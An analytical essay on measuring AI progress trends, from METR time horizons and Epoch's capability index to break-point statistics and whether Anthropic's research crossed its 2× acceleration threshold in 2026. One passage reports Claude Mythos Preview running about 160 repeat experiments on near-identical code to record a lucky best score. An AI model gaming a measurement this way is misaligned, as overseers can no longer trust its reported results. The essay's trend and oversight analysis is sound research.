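When METR changed its task set in January 2026, it unintentionally tested how much the choice of tasks affects the trend line. Most of the models stayed the same, but the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer models make the trend line steeper.

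| Models in the fit | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two versions show the same doubling time over the full period, partly because METR kept the old readings for the three earliest models. For the period since 2023, the older version implies growth of 4.6 times a year and the newer one 6.9 times. The interval for the newer doubling time, 107 to 161 days, doesn't contain the older estimate, although the versions share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Testing whether the doubling time really shortened in 2024 requires comparing periods within one version.

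Using entirely different tasks can change the trend line even more. Holmes and Schmitt applied METR's kind of curve to their mathematical problems, using the five fastest recorded human solvers of each, and found a doubling time of about 75 days. The length of the horizon depends just as much on the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. A logistic curve fitted to these rough figures gives a 50% horizon of about two hours in October, compared with the working week on METR's tasks. The March figures give about 50 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about five months.

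Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's line greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap in level supports this. The evidence on the rate of progress is weaker, because four success rates at two dates cannot distinguish a five-month doubling time from METR's 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks involving writing certain kinds of code, so a change in the mix of tasks could by itself change the average success rate.

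Recording only frontier models adds an upward bias. If several models have a true score of 100 and each measurement has an independent error of 3 points, the best of two scores would average 101.7 and the best of eight 104.3. If developers went from releasing two models a quarter to eight, the record would therefore rise by about 2.6 points without any improvement in the models. One score that is too high by chance can also hide the next few real advances, because a record never falls. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. Its list of models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and omissions like these can move a breakpoint in the trend by months.

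Better prompting and tools also raise scores. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small practice set, so newer models may benefit from better scaffolds as well as better training. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check the model's work. These gains are real improvements in what AI systems can do, but they mislead forecasters who attribute them to the models themselves, because a tool may cause a one-time jump that looks like a faster trend.

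METR measured this effect when it moved its tests to new software in version 1.1. On the old tasks, the horizon of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse with the new software, while the rise for Sonnet 4.5 was within the noise. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some were too far behind the frontier to matter much, and the oldest would have needed major scaffold changes.

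## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, and how can one tell?

The best-known capability indicators rose faster after 2024 than before it, at least in programming and mathematics. The size, date and cause of the change are much less certain, because there are few data points on either side of it and analysts looked for a break after seeing the data.

### Testing for a break at an unknown date

When an analyst knows in advance when a change may have happened, the test is simple. The analyst fits one line to the whole record, then separate lines to the readings before and after the date, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the errors by more than chance would explain. The Chow test measures this with

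F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) ÷ q] ÷ [RSS₂ ÷ (n − m)]

where RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, RSS₂ is the sum around the two lines, q is the number of extra parameters, n is the number of readings, and m is the number of parameters in the two-line fit.

An analyst who doesn't know when a change happened usually tries every plausible date and keeps the one with the largest F. Each extra date raises the chance of mistaking noise for a change. In a long record where nothing changes, a search for a change in one parameter would cross the ordinary 5% threshold roughly 40% of the time. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 how high the threshold must be to bring false alarms back to 5%. The table shows the corrected thresholds for q × F from Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, for a search over the middle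 70% of the record.

| Parameters that may change | Threshold if the date is known | Threshold if the analyst searches for it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| Two | 5.99 | 11.72 |

Even these thresholds are too low for short records. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a forecasting equation for US economic output on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, which had a 0.8% probability of arising by chance alone. Hansen then ran the same search on artificial records with no break and found that the probability was really 10.6%. The test is also weak near the end of a record, the part a forecaster cares about most. The date of a break can be even harder to determine than its existence. One standard method placed the possible break in the output equation between 1979 and 1982, and a more cautious one placed it anywhere from 1981 to 2011.

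Another safeguard charges a price for each extra parameter. Apart from a constant, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of a curve with k parameters is

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

and the curve with the lowest BIC wins. A bend in a line costs two parameters, the new slope and its date. With 17 readings, the price is 2 × ln(17) = 5.7, so the bend must lower the first term by more than that. The reduction is roughly comparable to q × F, for which Andrews's threshold is 9.11 if one parameter may change and the search covers the middle 80% of the record. BIC is therefore the more lenient of the two until a record has about 95 readings, and no capability record has that many frontier models.

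*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, ran such a search by trying a break at every model release date that left at least three models on each side. For one of its indicators, the F-statistic was largest for a break in December 2025. The errors from a single fitted line were negative in the middle of the period and positive at both ends, a pattern that either a break or a smooth curve that bends upward produces.

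### The break in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI ran a search of this kind on the ECI. It took 149 models released since December 2021 and kept the 17 readings at which the top score rose. It then fitted two line segments that met at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. It repeated the fit on resampled data to test how firm the answer was.

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
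|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, points per year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, points per year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The same method applied to METR's time horizon found growth 40% faster from October 2024.

The bend lowered the first term of the BIC by about 9.1, well above the penalty of 5.7, and the two-segment fit also had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resampled datasets. But 9.1 is almost equal to Andrews's 5% threshold of 9.11. That comparison is rough, because the threshold assumes a long record and explanatory variables without trends of their own, and the ECI analysis meets neither condition. Still, this record alone provides moderate statistical evidence of a bend.

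The early scores are a further weakness. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scored 104, with an interval of 82 to 110. Several other early models also have intervals that extend further below the estimate than above it. If their true scores were lower, the early slope would be steeper and the acceleration smaller. Epoch AI also left a comparison of its two segments with a smooth exponential curve for later work.

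### How soon a doubling of the pace would show

The paper behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how quickly its method would detect an acceleration. Epoch AI simulated a decade of progress at 0.55 units a year, on the paper's original scale, with about 60 models a year and 30 benchmarks. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The pace of progress doubled at a set date. The detector estimated the models' capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, fitted two line segments to the frontier models, and raised an alarm if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

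With moderate noise, it detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

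The method is fast partly because the simulated capability scores have little noise. In the paper's example, the noise is 0.05 units, or about one month of progress. The invented incident count that grew by 20% a year had noise equal to about 20 months of growth, so its trend took years to emerge.

The other reason is that the detector raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability to about 40%. Epoch AI calls the method ad hoc and recommends it for flagging possible accelerations to investigate by other means.

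On the real data, the detector also found a breakpoint in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the threshold of 2, so it would not have triggered the alarm.

### Four records and eight curves

Extra adjustable parts always improve a curve's fit to past readings, so a fairer test is to fit each curve to the earlier readings and see which better predicts the later ones. For example, with the invented readings 50, 53, 51, 56 and 57, a quadratic curve fits the first four slightly better than a straight line does, with a total squared error of 7.2 against 8.2. But the quadratic predicts 59 for the fifth reading, while the line predicts 56.5, which is closer to the actual 57.

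Epoch AI used this test in April 2026 on four indicators:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of problems;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

For each one it compared eight curves, from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

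| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a jump and a new constant pace |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two if BIC prefers them | changes at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount every year |
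| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The procedure is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on the next six months of readings, a horizon it had chosen in advance. It then repeated this to the end of the data, adding one reading at a time. The main conclusions held under all four ways it prepared the data, which included counting only record-setting models and drawing a line between successive records.

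To check whether a curve had ranked first by chance, Epoch AI removed one data point at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that ranked above the overall leader in at least 5% of these trials was counted among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate guide, not a formal test.

Three of the four indicators showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. Across these three, the reasoning split fit best, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But on any single indicator, several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

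This matters for anyone who extrapolates. Suppose one forecaster believes that an index rises by a steady 14 points a year, and another believes that its pace climbs steadily from 8 to 20 points a year over two years. Their curves match at the start and end of the two years and are never more than 3 points apart in between. The ECI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the top model of late 2025, was about 7 points wide, so the data could hardly distinguish the two curves. If both trends continued for two more years, the forecasts would be 24 points apart.

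The test itself has two limits. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four separate six-month stretches, so a curve that happened to fit one of them well gained a large advantage. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI added it to the list after reasoning models had already changed the record. In June 2024, nobody could have known to fit a separate line for them.

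WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules may explain this, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The record may also be too short to show a break, since it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, compared with two and a half years for the ECI. If the noise and the frequency of releases were equal, the early slope would be about four times as uncertain on WeirdML as on the ECI, because the error of a slope shrinks in proportion to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2.

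### A curve that levels off

Only two of the eight curves, the ones made of separate lines, can slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a slowdown fitted METR's data just as well. They fitted the time horizons of 15 frontier models with an S-curve, which steepens up to an inflection point and then levels off. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

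That comparison favours the S-curve because it uses squared errors in minutes, which the S-curve was fitted to minimise, while METR fits its line to logarithms. On this measure, a 20% miss on a horizon of 160 minutes counts 1,600 times as much as a 20% miss on a horizon of 4 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and that they judged theirs on the same data they fitted it to.

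The simple S-curve failed as a forecast within months. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so if that point came around June 2025, when the best horizons were about 100 minutes, the ceiling would be little more than three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, passed that in November 2025 with a horizon of 4.8 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Ge and colleagues had presented the curve mainly as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

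### Does the answer depend on the scale?

Whether AI progress appears to speed up can depend on the scale, because neither time horizons nor index scores measure capability in natural units. The increase in time horizon from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) is larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but a little more than one doubling on a logarithmic scale. The ECI's scale also rests on an assumption, because its logistic curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, which could turn a steady rise into an acceleration, or the reverse.

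Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon doesn't settle whether progress sped up. The paper behind the ECI reports that its scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon well (R² = 0.85), so the two scales have much the same shape. If that shape is wrong, both will show the same false change in trend.

Correcting the scale would not necessarily remove the acceleration. Between early 2023 and late 2024, frontier models' time horizons rose through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where, according to Nguyen and Fithian, difficulty for AI hardly rises. If they are right, models progressed less in those years than the time horizons suggest, and the speed-up afterwards was probably larger.

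Comparing dates avoids the problem, because stretching a scale never changes which model reached a level first. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, o1-preview, the first reasoning model, scored 135 in September 2024, and a model without reasoning took five months to match it. The next reasoning model to set a record, o1, stayed ahead of models without reasoning for about seven months, and o3 was still ahead of them after eight. Each match depends on a single score that could be off by several points. But if reasoning models were improving faster than other models, the gap in months would widen on any scale.

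The choice of scale also matters less for forecasting than for judging how much "better" AI has become. Epoch AI took the capability trend up to September 2024, extended it in a straight line, and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. A forecaster using that line would have made this error whatever the scale means.

### Tests that change along with the models

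Researchers write new benchmarks when models outgrow the old ones, and the new benchmarks test whatever the newest models are starting to do. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test long chains of reasoning in mathematics or programming, so reasoning models and tests suited to them arrived at about the same time.

A wrong estimate of a benchmark's steepness could create a false acceleration. Suppose scores on a new benchmark rise from 27% to 73%. If the benchmark's steepness is 1, the models gained 2 units of capability, but if it is 2, they gained only 1. The index has to estimate the steepness from the same scores, often with few models that were also tested on older benchmarks. If it sets the steepness of recent benchmarks too low, it overstates recent progress. METR's task set similarly joins collections of short tasks, which distinguish between older models, to collections of long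 ones, which distinguish between newer models. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened when METR (2026) changed the mix of tasks.

Epoch AI has partly tested for such effects. It refitted its original index 100 times on random selections of benchmarks, and the overall slope stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits. It also found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements than on those they don't. That gap equals two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size. These checks make it less likely that a few benchmarks, or deliberate optimisation for them, drive the overall trend. Both checks concern averages over the period, so they don't show whether the break in 2024 would hold up under similar checks.

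WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that does not join old tests to new ones, shows no acceleration. This could be because the break is an artefact of joining tests together, because the record is short, or because the test's rules prevent models from using their new skills. A better check would run every model since 2022 that is still available on one fixed set of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones that no model scores near 0% or 100%.

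### How general is the speed-up, and what caused it?

The three indicators that accelerated mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. None of the four indicators covers such work, so they can't be used to tell whether it did. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because WeirdML also asks for code that a program can score, and progress there did not accelerate.

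The split between reasoning and other models suggests that reasoning models caused the change, but the estimated dates seem too early. The best breakpoint for the ECI is April 2024, and the 90% range ends in August, a month before o1-preview came out. The method may explain this mismatch. Epoch AI's two segments had to meet at the breakpoint, so they could not represent a jump. The separate lines for reasoning and other models are nearly 5 points apart in September 2024 and would meet around February if extended backward. A jump in September would therefore move the estimated breakpoint earlier, to the spring.

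Some progress came early. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which does not reason before answering, is dated May 2024 in Epoch AI's data and scored 132, almost 6 points above the best model of that February. The interval for its score runs from 125 to 134, so the gain could be noise, or a sign that something else had already changed. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers began to use much more computing power when models answer questions and relied more on reinforcement learning late in training, and models began to write out their reasoning. The indicators cannot separate the effects of these changes, because the same models have all three.

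How long the faster pace should last depends on its cause. Ge and colleagues model capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. While one levels off, the other can keep capability growing, so progress from a series of separate technologies can look like steady exponential growth. They estimated that the underlying models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. By that estimate, the pace would fall unless another breakthrough arrived.

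## Can an AI developer detect its own acceleration in time?

The pace of progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled, probably because AI models now do much of the company's research work. Ge and colleagues' estimate had implied a slowdown. Anthropic had been watching for such an acceleration because its safety policy ties extra precautions to it, and from April 2026 it discussed its pace of progress in the documents it published with new models. The first reading showed an upward bend, which Anthropic treated as a one-off jump through the summer. On 10 November it declared its threshold met, about thirteen months after the faster trend appears to have begun.

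### What the threshold requires

Automation of AI research is one of the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model would reach that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or through "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic describes as roughly two years of AI progress in one. The company fears a feedback loop in which AI models speed up the development of better AI models, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

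In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the model's testing and safety report), Anthropic shortened its description of the second route to a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". One model far above the old trend line would not be enough to show this, because the gap has to keep growing with later models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the policy's 2× figure has two baselines. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest long stretch of progress it has seen without such help. The second baseline guards against starting the comparison in a slow period. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models improved about 2.3 times as fast as other models, so a developer that measured only from 2023 could record a doubling that human researchers had produced.

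Calling an acceleration "AI-attributable" requires evidence about causes, because more staff or computing power can also raise the pace. According to Zinner, the policy requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. AI need not cause the whole doubling, although the term "AI-attributable" can be read that way.

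Anthropic first measures the overall pace of its capability gains. If that pace has not risen, the company argues, AI cannot be accelerating it, so only a rise needs further investigation. The argument fails if something else is slowing progress at the same time. For example, if good research ideas become harder to find and AI makes up the difference, the pace would look constant even though AI was contributing a great deal. Anthropic reported something close to this in August, when it called its recent models a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

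### The first reading

Anthropic introduced its slope-ratio test in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The test uses the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, to those in Epoch AI's index. Few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, so scores on the two indices are not comparable. The test has three steps:

1. Take each Anthropic model's highest score across its settings, and keep only the frontier models.
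2. Choose a breakpoint, and calculate the slope ratio from the line segments before and after it.
3. Repeat this with a breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest.

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. One unusually high score is enough to produce such a range. A reader's comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Mythos Preview, quotes figures from Anthropic's next system card, in which the old line rose by 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The table shows the slope ratio if the later segment begins on the old line and runs straight to Mythos Preview.

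| Start of the later segment | Later slope, points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before Mythos Preview | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4 months before | 31 | 2.3 |
| 12 months before | 19 | 1.4 |

As the later segment gets longer, the ratio falls towards 1 if only a jump occurred and settles at 2 if the slope really doubled. Trying more breakpoints in April could not distinguish these cases, because they differ only in later models' results.

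To test the result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and checked whether the ratio held. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to check whether the index made every new model look like a break at first. Anthropic reports that removing data confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but it concludes a few pages later that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because most were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were left to place the model on the scale.

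### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but gave four reasons to doubt that AI had doubled the pace. The most direct was that the people responsible for the gains told the company they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic keeps the advances secret. METR later came to a similar view of late 2025, concluding that causes other than AI probably played a large role.

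Anthropic also argued that a model's scores reflect the help its developers had from earlier models, so any acceleration that Mythos Preview caused would appear only in its successors' scores. That is correct, but it is a reason for worry as well as patience, because a test based on scores will always detect acceleration at least one model generation late.

The third reason was that productivity and progress are different quantities. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimated that the overall pace had risen by less than a factor of two. Doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply

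pace = productivity^0.19

because 40^0.19 is about 2. Fourfold productivity would then raise the pace by about 30%. Anthropic did not publish the exponent, and the conclusion depends on it heavily.

In the first weeks, Anthropic staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic investigated, each contribution turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that following up only positive claims biases this evidence, since nobody looked for contributions that staff had overlooked.

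The company concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing researchers. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In one failure, the model was asked to make some code faster and, after it had finished optimising, ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

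### The jump that did not grow

Claude Opus 4.7, the next model, scored below Mythos Preview and only 1.0 point above the old line, so it did not enter the slope calculation. Opus 4.8 did not enter it either. Mythos 5 entered it in June with 161.29 points, 2.4 points above the best score of any Mythos Preview version. The old slope would have added about 2.3 points in the two months between these models.

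Anthropic saw this as evidence against a feedback loop. If AI had begun to compound the company's progress, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was, but the two were about equally far above it. The inference is sound, but two months provided little evidence. A doubled slope would have raised Mythos 5's score by only about 2 points, while the 95% interval for that score ran from 157.32 to 165.39.

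Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so only scores from the same fit can be compared. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.29 to 159.46. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98. At 13.6 points a year, its 0.7-point lead over the old Mythos 5 score is less than three weeks of progress, while its 2.5-point lead over the new one is more than two months.

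The intervals are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two refits share most of their data, so for a simple average they would vary only half as much as averages of entirely new sets of benchmarks. If AECI scores behave similarly, the interval for Mythos 5.1, which runs from 158.20 to 169.00, should be about twice as wide. Even as published, it covers more than nine months of progress at the old slope.

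Hardware changes affected another of Anthropic's indicators, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Until June, the tests ran on whatever type of processor was available. When Anthropic repeated them on one fixed type, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42× to 61×, while Opus 4.6's stayed at about 30×. The newer model's lead therefore grew from 41% to 98%, although neither model had changed.

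By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had concluded that recent evidence suggested the jump at Mythos Preview was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward", and that the slope had since returned to normal. It added that its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration.

However, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the September card for Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and the figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7.

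### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and forecasts for future models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain than the interval suggests. Most of its staff on the project think Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

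The choice of method matters more than the sampling error. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have been partly catching up, which could explain the drop. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic's growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low, and a slow baseline inflates any slope ratio. It also says the AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, which may have led to an overestimate. METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

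METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Anthropic fears), explains why METR rejected several other explanations. A hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it has lasted.

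Duration alone is weak evidence, though, because progress stayed faster for more than a year after the breakthrough of reasoning models, at a time when AI could do little research. METR had further evidence for its 80%, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

### Why released models showed only a jump

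| Source | Reading | Interpretation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | A real bend, due to human research |
| Opus 4.7 card | 1.0 point above the old line | On the old trend |
| Mythos 5 card, June | AECI of 161.29 (157.32 to 165.39) | No acceleration beyond the jump |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August | Acceleration of less than 2× | Threshold not met |
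| Mythos 5.1 card | AECI of 161.98 (158.20 to 169.00) | A one-time event |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5× | No model designated as over the threshold |
| Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7× | No model designated as over the threshold |
| METR, 5 November | 1.9× since October 2025 (1.5 to 2.8) | About twice the old pace, mostly due to AI |
| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | No slope ratio quoted | Threshold not met by this model, with some uncertainty |

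A jump and a steeper slope give almost the same prediction at first. The next table shows how far above the old line Anthropic's best model would be with a single jump of 5.8 points, and with a slope that became 1.9 times as steep in October 2025.

| Date | One-off jump | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| June 2026 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| August 2026 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

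In April the two differed by 0.3 points, too little to detect with any version of the index. By October they differed by more than 6 points, so a model from that month should have been enough to distinguish them. The released models stayed about as far above the line as Mythos Preview, which is consistent with a jump.

But Anthropic had stopped releasing its best models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. According to Rodriguez, all three are better than any model available to the public. Mythos 5.1 was therefore a frontier model only among those Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz, who had always doubted the one-jump account, considers it a valid reading of the public models but untenable once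 the internal models are included.

Trends in released models partly reflect companies' decisions about what to release. If a company holds back its strongest systems, its public trend flattens even while its research speeds up, and outsiders will learn of the acceleration only from a later release or from an inspector with access. Counting only frontier models does not help, because that rule can only select from the models in the data.

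Adding unreleased models can also distort the trend if the analyst doesn't date every model the same way. Suppose a company releases its models two months after training ends. If the analyst dated the older models by release and the newest one by the end of training, a year of progress would appear to have taken ten months, and the slope over that year would look 20% steeper than it was.

### How much faster do researchers say they work?

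Benchmarks lag behind research, so Anthropic also asks its staff how much AI helps them. These reports arrive early but are hard to interpret.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and Claude Opus 4.6. METR considered the report's own evidence inadequate, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low only because of other evidence that had come in since. It said the staff survey was poorly framed, with too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research.

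The survey about Mythos Preview was just as small. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from almost zero to 27%. Anthropic did not discuss the answers with the respondents this time, though it suspected that doing so would reduce the number of "yes" answers, as it had for the previous model.

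The estimate of fourfold productivity came with even less detail. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question people were given and how long they spent on it, and notes that the figure was almost the only direct public evidence on acceleration. METR suspected that the estimate was too high.

METR has reason to be wary of such figures. In a randomized trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI models have improved so much that we can't use this result to judge how fast people work with them now, but it shows that people can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

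Counts of output avoid the problem of self-assessment but can mislead in other ways. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies that AI coding tools alone have at least doubled each researcher's effective output. This follows from standard economic models if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. Under the formula implied by Anthropic's April estimates, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by only 14%.

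By autumn, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures came from informal polls and interviews. Under the same formula, twelvefold productivity makes the pace 1.6 times as fast. If staff overestimated their productivity by a factor of two, the pace would still be 1.4 times as fast. The exponent matters more. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.19, twelvefold productivity would more than double the pace.

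METR's own attribution gives a similar number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast, and AI multiplies that pace by 1.6. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be a coincidence because all the inputs are rough.

### Did Anthropic cross the threshold, and when could it have known?

In its August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR thinks the public version understated it. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at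 both organisations leaned towards "not yet". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. If the later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is read as a range of plausible values, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is between a third and a little over a half. The causal condition is just as uncertain. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. This meets the condition as Zinner describes the policy, because AI supplies a substantial part of the doubling. If AI alone had to double the pace, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the baseline at the same 80% share.

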